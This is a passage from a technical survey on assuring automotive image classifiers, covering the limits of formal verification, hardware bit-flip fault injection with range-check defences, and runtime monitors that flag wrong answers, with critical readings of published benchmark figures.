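The CIFAR-10 classifier in Zhao and colleagues' reliability study was right more than 91% of the time. Making a network provably robust to a 3% change, which a person would hardly notice, therefore greatly reduces its accuracy. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, so the true share of robust images may be slightly higher.

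Regions that represent physical changes can be even smaller. In another set of tasks, the network has to keep recognising the same object when a camera in a room moves or turns. The permitted shifts are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and the permitted turns of the order of 0.00025 degrees, whereas a camera on a moving robot shakes far more. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these 100 properties and disproved six.

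A more basic problem is that nobody can write a formula for "an image of a stop sign in snow". Changes in brightness or contrast are easier to specify, and Neurify supports them. For more complicated changes, researchers place an image generator in front of the classifier and verify the two as one network. The region to verify is then defined by the generator's few settings instead of thousands of pixels.

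In one competition set, a generator distorted handwritten digits by slanting them. Six tools solved all 72 tasks, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. Regions defined by a generator are much closer to what an assessor cares about. But a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and an engineer still has to show that these resemble images affected by real snow or dirt.

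Proof is most convincing when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, as in the aircraft and vehicle-selection networks, because an engineer can then state the requirement exactly and cover a large part of the operating range.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits. Consider this one-neuron network:

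z = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) and y = z − 16,777,216

Suppose a program computes y by adding 16,777,216 to x and then subtracting 16,777,216. With exact arithmetic, y equals x for any positive x, so one can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x lies between 0.5 and 1. But the next 32-bit floating-point number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and y is 0. The program therefore violates the property, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

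Trained networks rarely contain weights like these, although a malicious supplier could insert them. In ordinary networks, rounding matters mainly for inputs where two classes have almost equal scores. For those inputs, the predicted class can depend on the order in which a processor adds the numbers, so a classifier may classify the same input differently in the car than on the engineer's computer.

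The competition organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of a task by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, the altered input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because their reference software also rounds.

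With outward rounding, a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them despite rounding errors in its own calculations. Neurify does this. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors for calculations on CPUs, but not for the faster calculations on GPUs. A proof about the deployed classifier must also account for rounding by the hardware in the car.

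### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. The competition's count of incorrect answers includes false proofs as well as counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. An early version of Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A corrupted counterexample is comparatively harmless, because anyone can run it and see that it doesn't work.

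A false proof is more dangerous and harder to detect. The organisers discover one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer and eight of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers came from tasks whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual search methods tend to miss them.

On the vision transformer tasks, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. Its result could be a real advance, or some of its proofs could be wrong. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and on the CIFAR-100 tasks it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer tasks also may not expose unsound verifiers, as their designers warn.

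Some competition entries do not always attempt a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values, and if it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, but the competition counted 204 of them as proved. NNV includes an option based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who writes "formally verified" in a safety case should therefore state which method produced the result.

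Vibecheck came second, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. None of its answers was judged incorrect over more than 3,000 tasks. This is a good record, but it comes from testing, and the tool is meant to provide stronger assurance than testing can.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. The verifier writes down its reasoning in enough detail for a much simpler program to check it. For the claim that y never exceeds 1 in the small network, the certificate could be:

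1. Either x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ < x₂.
2. In the first case, y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
3. In the second case, y = x₂ − x₁. Adding x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover all possibilities and that the additions are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A verifier may take hours to find the splits, but a correct checker will catch any mistake in the resulting proof.

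The competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal and cite research on generating them, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. The practical obstacle is the certificates' size, since proving a hard property may require a very large number of cases.

Another approach is to prove the verification software correct. This is much more realistic for a small checker than for a verifier that has tens of thousands of lines of code (Neurify has about 26,000) and calls commercial solvers. Less ambitious checks also help. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and tests whether every neuron's value lies within the bounds ACT has calculated. Any value outside them reveals a bug. An engineer can also run two independently written verifiers, though qualifying either for use in certification is a separate task.

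Even a checked certificate applies only to the network and property in the files the checker reads. If someone converts the network to another format for the car's processor, or a memory fault changes one of its weights, the car runs a different network from the one in the proof.

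## Injecting hardware faults

A network that has passed every test and proof can still give a wrong answer if a bit flips in the car's memory. Neutrons from cosmic rays, alpha particles from the chip's own materials and electrical interference can cause such flips. Engineers call this a soft error because it changes the data without damaging the hardware. Most data and robustness tools don't account for soft errors, and nn-dependability-kit's safety argument assumes that the hardware has no faults.

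A fault injector is a program that flips bits deliberately while a classifier runs and compares the answers with those of an undisturbed run. Each flip has one of three outcomes:

- The class stays the same.
- The program crashes, or produces an infinite or undefined value that a simple check can catch.
- The class changes without any warning, which is silent data corruption.

Silent data corruption is the main danger for the sign classifier. If the program crashes, the car can slow down or run it again, but the car receives no warning when the classifier misreads a stop sign as a speed limit.

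### One flipped bit

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷. The other bits matter much less:

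| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The effect also depends on the original value. The top exponent bit of 3 is already 1, so flipping it turns 3 into almost zero.

Many networks in small devices store their weights as 8-bit integers. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a step size that the layer shares. Flipping one bit changes the weight by at most 128 steps. With a step size of 0.01, the network stores 0.5 as 50, and flipping the top bit gives −78, or −0.78. That is a large error for one weight, but the network can often tolerate it.

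*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the rule that a bit flip in an integer adds or subtracts an amount, while a flip in an exponent multiplies the value. It also identifies the step size as a weak point of 8-bit networks, because it is a floating-point number and a flip in it distorts every weight in the layer. A random flip rarely hits the step size, because a layer has thousands of weights and only one step size.

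The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one corrupted weight can distort a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces. A flip in a single output initially affects only one position. An error near the end of the network has little chance of disappearing. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost every fault in the operation that picks the highest score changed the answer, while faults in subtractions rarely did.

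### How injectors place faults

TensorFI is an injector for networks written in TensorFlow, which represents a network as a graph of operations. It makes a copy of the graph in which every operation can corrupt its own result. An engineer chooses in a configuration file which operations to corrupt and whether to flip a bit, insert a random value or set the result to zero. Runs with faults took 77 times as long on average as runs without, but a typical experiment with 10,000 injections still finished in three to four hours. InjectTF2, from *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020), injects faults layer by layer and supports TensorFlow 2.

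PyTorchFI is the best-known equivalent for PyTorch. It corrupts a layer's output with a hook, a small function that PyTorch runs whenever the layer finishes. It can change weights directly because they are in memory before the network runs.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTorchALFI, an extension of this tool that draws all the faults in advance and saves the layer, position and bit of each. An engineer can then apply the same flips to the original classifier and to a protected version, so that any difference in their results comes from the protection, not the choice of flips.

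PyTorchALFI can also choose layers in proportion to their size:

probability of a layer = number of values in the layer / number of values in the network

If one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 99,000, the first receives 1% of the flips and the second 99%. Choosing between the layers with equal probability would make each weight in the small layer 99 times as likely to change as one in the large layer, whereas a particle striking a memory chip is about as likely to hit one weight as another.

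Newer injectors give engineers more control over the faults or test the network on its target processor. *MRFI* (2023) lets engineers write their own rules for selecting and corrupting values. *SPINE* (2026) connects to the processor through a debugger and flips bits in the stored integer weights. It adds flips to one layer at a time until the network makes a mistake, then reports how many flips each layer tolerated.

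### How many flips are enough?

The basic estimate is the share p of injected flips that change the class. For n random flips, the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 200 of 10,000 bit flips change the predicted class, the estimated rate is 2%, give or take 0.27 percentage points. This margin accounts only for the random choice of flips, not the choice of inputs. The TensorFI experiments used 10,000 injections per setting, 1,000 on each of ten inputs, and ten images are far too few to represent the range of road conditions.

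Engineers often want a separate rate for each layer and bit position, so that they know what to protect. With a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence, a simple random sample could need almost 16,600 flips for every combination. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce this number by taking the original values into account. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network without faults and record how often each value occurs in a layer.
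2. For each bit position, divide the values into ranges in which a flip causes a similar numerical change.
3. Assign more injections to ranges that are common or whose effect on the answer is hard to predict.
4. Measure the failure rate in each range, and weight it by how often that range occurs, just as an operational profile weights the error rates for day and night.

Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with two earlier sampling methods on ResNet8, a network small enough for an exhaustive test of flips in its layer outputs:

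| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive test | 9,437,184 | not given |
| Earlier iterative method | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Earlier one-shot method | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI's estimates stayed within 1 point of the exhaustive results. However, the number of injections depends on an advance guess about how harmful flips in each range will be. Of 88 settings for this guess, 28 missed the 1-point margin for at least one layer and bit. The recommended setting was well within the range that met the margin for ResNet8, but nobody can run the same check on a large network because the exhaustive test would take too long.

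### Flips in three image classifiers

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used an injector based on PyTorchFI to test three ImageNet classifiers. They flipped one random bit per image, in ten rounds of 10,000 injections. "Silent" in this table is the share of flips that silently changed a correct answer, and "top bit" is the share of those changes that came from the top exponent bit:

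| Network | Weights: silent | Weights: top bit | Layer outputs: silent | Layer outputs: top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 24.5% |

The weights of these networks are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is always 0 and flipping it gives a huge number. Only one random flip in 32 hits this bit, so a rate of 1.8% for ResNet-50 means that about 57% of the flips that hit it changed the class. ReLU probably made many of the others harmless, since it turns a huge negative number into zero. Layer outputs vary more than weights, so flips in other exponent bits and the sign bit are dangerous there as well. Flips in the fraction bits never changed the class.

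Readers need to know which bits the researchers flipped to interpret a published rate. Gräfe and colleagues report 11.8% for VGG-16, almost five times the figure in the table. They flipped only exponent bits, so one in eight flips hit the top exponent bit instead of one in 32.

### Range checks as a defence

The most dangerous bit flips produce very large numbers, so limiting a network's values can protect it. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that does this automatically. Ranger runs the network on about 20% of the training data and records the largest output of each activation function, such as ReLU. It then modifies the network so that any value above this maximum is reduced to it.

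Ranger also limits the results of some operations that follow. In one example, the outputs of a ReLU layer never exceed 10, and the next operation keeps the largest of several outputs, so its result should not exceed 10 either. If a bit flip changes that result from 2 to 1,026, Ranger reduces it to 10. The value is still wrong, but the error is now small enough that the network has a good chance of choosing the right class.

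In tests with TensorFI on six classifiers, Ranger lowered the average rate of silent corruption from 14.92% to 0.44%, with about 0.5% more arithmetic. One of the six, a GTSRB classifier, kept its fault-free accuracy of 99.74%. The tests left out the last layer, where limiting values does not help. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman suggest protecting that layer by calculating it twice.

The rate without protection was much higher than in Geissler and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because these networks used 32-bit fixed-point numbers. Such numbers have many high bits that ordinary values don't need, and flipping any of them causes a large error. An 8-bit integer is safer mainly because it cannot hold a large number.

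Geissler and colleagues found that Ranger's choice of replacement value was not the best one for faulty weights. A corrupted weight can push a whole feature map above the limit, and Ranger then fills the map with the maximum value. They compared it with two alternatives:

- Clipper replaces every out-of-range value with zero.
- Backflip estimates the original value from the size of the corrupted one. For example, a value more than 2⁶⁴ times the limit must come from a flip of the top exponent bit in a small number, so Backflip sets it to zero.

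With ten flips per image in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks silently misclassified at least half of the images. Clipper and Backflip reduced this share to about 1% or less, while Ranger was much less effective on VGG-16 and AlexNet.

In a test on traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues counted an error as critical if, for instance, the network labelled a pedestrian as background. Flips in layer outputs often caused such errors. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 91% of the most frequent critical confusions from these flips, and more than 99% of those from flips in weights.

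A range check can also raise an alarm. In the single-flip tests, about 99% or more of the silent errors involved at least one out-of-range value. False alarms were rare on ordinary images. For VGG-16, normal values exceeded Ranger's limits in 5 of 50,000 cases. False alarms could be more common in heavy snow or with a new camera, because the limits come from the training data.

In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) instead add a separate detector that uses the relations between a network's classes to recognise misclassifications caused by corrupted parameters. They report over 90% accuracy for single errors. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test cases were misclassified. If only 2% of bit flips cause a misclassification, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time.

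### Comparison with radiation beams

Both tests of range checks used simulated bit flips, the kind of fault that produces huge values. Real particles can do other kinds of damage. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed graphics processors (GPUs) running several networks to neutron beams, for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal operation.

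A GPU runs parallel threads in groups of 32, called warps. A particle that hits the shared control logic can corrupt all 32 results at once, and injecting a single bit flip does not reproduce this. The team therefore modified NVBitFI, which corrupts the results of individual GPU instructions, to insert random values or zeros into a whole warp.

In the object detector YOLOv3, a mixture of four fault types changed the detections 8.66 times as often as single bit flips did with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times as often with 16-bit numbers. The mixture's rate was close to the rate in the beam, so injecting only single bit flips would have made the detector look much safer than it was.

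The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the team injected 2,000 faults of each type instead of using proportions measured in hardware. It also injected them on video frames where the beam had already changed the detections.

The beam tests also showed that error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, removed mainly harmless errors, because it cannot correct faults in the computing units and control logic. With it enabled, the share of silent errors that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61% for an older version of YOLO.

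*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports the finding about single flips. It injected faults into the logic gates of a modern GPU design, using more than three million hours of simulator time, and single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), simulated flips in weights and layer outputs cannot reproduce faults that affect the order in which a chip carries out its instructions.

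Instruction-level injectors are more realistic but depend on the GPU's software. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that NVBitFI failed with a newer NVIDIA driver, so the researchers had to write their own injector.

Beam tests use real particles but reveal little about where an error began. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a test of one circuit board running a small network on ten CIFAR-10 images. The researchers observed two output errors and could not trace the path of either. They warn that their error rates apply only to that system and test procedure.

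An injector also cannot measure how often faults occur, because it creates them itself. That rate has to come from the chip's manufacturer or a radiation test. Chen, Narayanan and colleagues cite a limit of 10 failures per billion hours for the strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars. If the memory that holds the sign classifier suffers 500 flips per billion hours, and an injector shows that 2% of flips change the class, the result is 10 failures per billion hours, exactly the limit. If the 2% has a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 15.

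## Runtime monitors that judge one input

A sign classifier will make some mistakes on the road, where nobody is labeling the signs to catch them. A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the classifier and decides whether the car may use its output. The range checks that catch flipped bits are a simple kind of monitor. Other monitors judge one image at a time and try to detect wrong answers that the classifier gives even when its hardware works.

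### Accepting and rejecting answers

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and its monitor rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. For 10,000 signs, the four possible outcomes have these counts:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 9,025 | 100 |
| Monitor rejects | 475 | 400 |

The car acts on 9,125 answers, or about 91%, and 100 of them are wrong. The monitor therefore cuts the error rate from 5% to about 1.1%, but it also rejects 475 right answers. Its precision, the share of rejected answers that are wrong, is 400/875, or 46%.

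Precision depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate classifier needs a monitor with far fewer false alarms. If the classifier were right 99.5% of the time, the same monitor would reject about 498 right answers and only 40 wrong ones, a precision of 7%.

As with detectors of memory faults, the share of correct decisions is misleading, since a monitor that accepted everything would score 95% here. Several studies instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If a monitor rejects a wrong answers and b right ones, and accepts c wrong answers and d right ones, then:

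MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for one that rejects at random. The monitor in the example has an MCC of 0.58.

### Recording which neurons are on

nn-dependability-kit's monitor checks whether a new image activates a similar combination of neurons to images that the network classified correctly in training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build it in these steps:

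1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output.
2. Run the training images through the finished network again. For each one that it classifies correctly, write down 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off.
3. Store these patterns separately for each class.
4. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differences is called the Hamming distance, and the enlarged set is the class's "comfort zone".
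5. In use, look up the new image's pattern in the comfort zone of the predicted class, and give a warning if it is not there.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the stop signs in the training data produced only the patterns 1010 and 1011. The network then classifies a new image as a stop sign, and the image produces the pattern 1000. With γ = 0, the monitor gives a warning because 1000 is not a stored pattern. With γ = 1, it accepts the classification because 1000 differs from 1010 only in the third neuron.

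The comfort zone grows quickly in such a small layer. It contains 2 of the 16 possible patterns with γ = 0, 8 with γ = 1 and 14 with γ = 2, which leaves only 0100 and 0101 to cause a warning. With γ = 3, no pattern would cause a warning. Cheng and colleagues choose γ by increasing it step by step on labelled validation images until a large share of the warnings are for images the network misclassified.

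The kit stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which works like a series of yes-or-no tests with shared branches. For 1010 and 1011, the tests are whether the first neuron is on, the second off and the third on. The fourth needs no test because it can be either on or off. A lookup takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains. To enlarge the comfort zone by one step, the program ignores each neuron in turn and combines the results. Ignoring the first neuron of 1010, for example, adds 0010.

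In practice, such diagrams can handle around 200 neurons. For larger layers, engineers monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score. In the layer just before the output, these are the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, for that class.

### Results for digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, using a layer of 40 neurons, and on GTSRB. For GTSRB they built a monitor only for stop signs, using 25% of the 84 neurons in a layer. The counts in the last column are reconstructed from the published percentages, which fit 10,000 MNIST images and 240 GTSRB images:

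| Data | γ | Images with a warning | Precision of warnings | Wrong answers / warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 / 766 |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 / 201 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 / 60 |
| GTSRB stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 / 79 |
| GTSRB stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 / 36 |
| GTSRB stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 / 17 |
| GTSRB stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 / 11 |

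A larger γ made the warnings more precise in both cases, but on MNIST the monitor also missed many more errors. It caught 69% of the network's 119 errors with γ = 0 but only 16% with γ = 2. For stop signs the trade-off was much better. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the false alarms from 71 to 5, while the number of errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. However, the precision at γ = 3 is based on only 11 warnings, 6 of them correct, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 23% to 83%.

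Cheng and colleagues emphasise that when the monitor gives a warning, no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. They expect this guarantee to make certification easier than a statistical claim would. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that raise no warning. On MNIST with γ = 2, the monitor gave no warning for 100 of the 119 wrong answers, and in the retinal trial it gave none for nearly all the errors.

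Later versions record more than whether each neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls into. It also proposes a robust version that does not raise a warning when an input differs only slightly from a training input.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the Hamming distance is harder to interpret when each neuron is encoded with more bits. If the four ranges have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second range to the third changes two bits, while jumping from the first to the third changes only one. The tutorial also describes monitors that count the differing bits without decision diagrams, and others that record only the range of each neuron's values.

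### Agreement between layers

SelfChecker compares a network's final answer with the answers its inner layers indicate, because a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten 6 that a network classifies as a 1. The network's three convolutional layers indicate 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differ from the final answer, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests 6 instead.

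SelfChecker infers a class from each layer using kernel density estimation, the smoothing method also used in cell-based reliability models. For each layer and class, it estimates how the neuron values of the training images are distributed. It then picks, for each layer, the class under which a new image's neuron values are most likely.

Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker uses labelled validation images to choose the best combination of layers for each class. It also compares its suggested alternative with the network's answer and raises no alarm if they are the same.

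Xiao and colleagues compared it with three other monitors on ten combinations of network and image collection. These are the averages:

| Monitor | What it inspects | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | Agreement between layers | 60.6% | 2.0% |
| Dissector | Extra classifiers trained on inner layers | 60.1% | 7.7% |
| ConfidNet | Confidence estimated by a second network | 54.3% | 4.0% |
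| SelfOracle | How well an autoencoder reconstructs the image | 10.7% | 5.3% |

SelfOracle was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for video sequences. SelfChecker caught 84% of the wrong answers for one CIFAR-100 network but only 42% for a network that classifies clothing.

Like the calibration methods, SelfChecker assumes that images in use resemble the labelled data.

### Preconditions and learned rules

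DeepInfer uses a network's weights to derive conditions on the input, starting from a condition on the output and working backwards through the layers (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*). For example, if the last step were y = 2x and y had to be at least 0.5, x would have to be at least 0.25. DeepInfer uses validation data to set limits on how far inputs may violate these conditions. It then checks each new input against them and labels the network's answer correct, incorrect or uncertain.

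DeepInfer derives the conditions from the network rather than from examples, but it needs data to set the limits. Working backwards also requires a simplified version of the network, which is harder to produce when there are more inputs. DeepInfer's developers tested it on tables of data with at most 28 inputs, such as credit applications, and not on images.

Prophecy, from NASA's SafeDNN project, learns rules from inputs that the network classified correctly and inputs that it misclassified. For each layer, Prophecy builds a decision tree that separates the two groups by their neuron values. One branch might predict that the network's answer is wrong whenever neuron 12 is off and neuron 30 has a value above 0.7. The trees then vote on whether to trust a new answer, and a tie counts as uncertain.

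These rules are easier to read than a set of density estimates. But a very accurate network makes few mistakes on its training data, so Prophecy has few examples of wrong answers to learn from. Pinconschi and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop Prophecy, were the first to use it for this purpose.

### Wrappers for classifiers that nobody can open

A carmaker that buys a classifier may have no access to its neurons. SPROUT is an open-source monitor for such cases. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of each answer's uncertainty into a decision to accept or reject that answer. Measures used in this field include the entropy of the scores, the gap between the two highest scores, and whether the answer changes when the input changes slightly.

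Combining measures makes sense because answers can be wrong for different reasons. Khokhar and colleagues, following an earlier survey, distinguish ordinary classification errors, unknown inputs and deliberately manipulated inputs. An image that falls between two classes often has a small gap between its top scores, while an image of an unknown object may have a large gap.

SPROUT was tested on 35 datasets of images and tables with more than 20 classifiers, one of the broadest tests of such a monitor. It reportedly rejected a significant portion of the wrong answers, and all of them in some cases. A monitor that rejects every answer also catches every error, so the second result means little without the share of right answers that SPROUT rejected in those cases.

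Rejecting an answer helps only if the rest of the system can handle the rejection. If the monitor rejects the classification of a stop sign and the car drives on, the result is no better than a misreading. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues therefore treat the classifier as one part of a larger system. A fail-controlled classifier can classify correctly, misclassify or reject, and ideally it rejects only the answers that would have been wrong. After a rejected road sign classification, the car could consult GPS data or ask the driver to take over.

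One study compares nine designs for classifier systems. An input processor was a good choice if the system could tolerate more rejections. Recovery blocks, which in general try an alternative when the first result fails a check, were better when accuracy had priority. Other designs let several classifiers vote, which works only if the classifiers make different mistakes. The study therefore also describes a "double fault" measure, the share of inputs that all of the classifiers misclassify.

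### Scores for unfamiliar images

Many monitors calculate a score for how unfamiliar an image is and reject images beyond a threshold. This is called out-of-distribution detection. OpenOOD is an open-source library that implements many of these methods and compares them on common data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested six monitors, including these:

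- The softmax method rejects images whose highest softmax score is low.
- The energy method uses the logits before softmax turns them into shares of 1.
- ReAct limits unusually high neuron values in the last layer, and then applies one of the first two methods.
- The Mahalanobis method measures how far the image's neuron values are from those of the training images, relative to their normal spread.
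- Outside-the-Box stores the range of neuron values in training as one or more boxes and rejects anything outside them.

The energy method uses this formula:

familiarity = ln(exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + …)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 and logits of 10, 8 and 6 both give a highest softmax score of 0.87. The energy method gives them different familiarity values, 4.14 and 10.14, because it keeps information that softmax discards.

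The energy method can still give high scores to inputs far from the training data. In the toy network with two inputs, enlarging the input from (1, 0) to (10, 0) raises the familiarity from 4 to 40, so the method would treat the more distant input as more familiar. The Mahalanobis method and Outside-the-Box are less prone to this because they compare an image's neuron values with those from training.

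### The 2021 benchmark

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors on 79 test sets built mainly from GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The test sets mixed ordinary images with new classes, noise, damaged images, changes such as snow or rotation, and deliberate attacks. ALOOC checked how well another network could reconstruct the image, Outside-the-Box inspected neuron values, and ODIN inspected adjusted softmax scores.

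They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random monitor. Of 33 published values of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for new classes, attacks and changed conditions, only two exceeded 0.25. On familiar images, the monitors also rejected many correct classifications. The sign classifier's MCC fell from 0.96 on its own to between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor.

These results are a serious warning because Ferreira and colleagues chose monitors that had done best in their original papers. The underlying scores may still be useful, though. ODIN, for example, divides the logits by 1,000, which pushes all 43 scores close to 1/43, or 0.0233. It came without a rejection threshold, so the team set one at 0.0237. At that threshold, ODIN rejected 85% to 100% of the familiar signs in the published examples. A different threshold might have given a much better result.

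The difference between ALOOC's results on heavy snow and heavy fog is harder to explain. It did very well on snow, with an MCC of 0.81 and no false alarms on ordinary signs. On fog, it rejected 93% of the ordinary signs and its MCC was −0.28. The ordinary signs in both tests came from the same collection, so something other than the weather probably affected the result. The classifier was also a small, older type of network with about 100,000 parameters.

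Processing took between 0.025 and 0.23 seconds per image, and about 96% of that time went to monitoring rather than classification. A car at 90 km/h travels almost 6 metres in 0.23 seconds.

### The 2024 replication

Pinconschi and colleagues repeated the published experiments for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then compared both tools with Prophecy. They used 29 small networks for tabular data and one network for CIFAR-10.

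SelfChecker performed about as well as originally reported on the one image network that its developers had supplied. It caught 64.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.0% of the right ones, compared with 61.9% and 2.0% in the original results. The network's error rate was 19.6% without the monitor. Using the monitor greatly reduced it, but 8.3% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

DeepInfer's results matched the published figures for the diabetes and house price networks but not for the bank marketing and credit networks. A match did not show that the tool was useful. For one house price network, DeepInfer accepted all 292 answers, although 147 were wrong. It could not process images until Pinconschi and colleagues changed its code, and SelfChecker needed changes to process tables, while Prophecy ran on both images and tables.

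In the comparison, DeepInfer had the highest average MCC on tabular data, at 0.41, against 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. The published counts cast doubt on this ranking. The CIFAR-10 network made 1,955 errors, so the errors a monitor caught and those it missed should add up to 1,955, but for DeepInfer they add up to 4,401. The columns for caught errors and false alarms seem to have been swapped, because switching them back gives exactly the right total for DeepInfer and Prophecy on all 30 networks.

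Recalculating with the columns exchanged gives these results for CIFAR-10 (SelfChecker's counts needed no correction):

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Published MCC | Recalculated MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DeepInfer, modified | 76.3% | 48.9% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced examples | 72.8% | 18.8% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

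On the tables, DeepInfer's average MCC falls from 0.41 to about −0.05, which is no better than chance, and Prophecy's falls to about 0.21. SelfChecker's counts for most of the bank and house price networks don't match the number of mistakes those networks made, so its average on the tables is unreliable too.

SelfChecker was clearly the best of the three on images, but this conclusion is based on a single network with 80% accuracy. It also needed the most memory, about 41 gigabytes to prepare it on CIFAR-10. "Balanced examples" in the table means that Prophecy learned from a more even mix of right and wrong answers, which made it far more useful.

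### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

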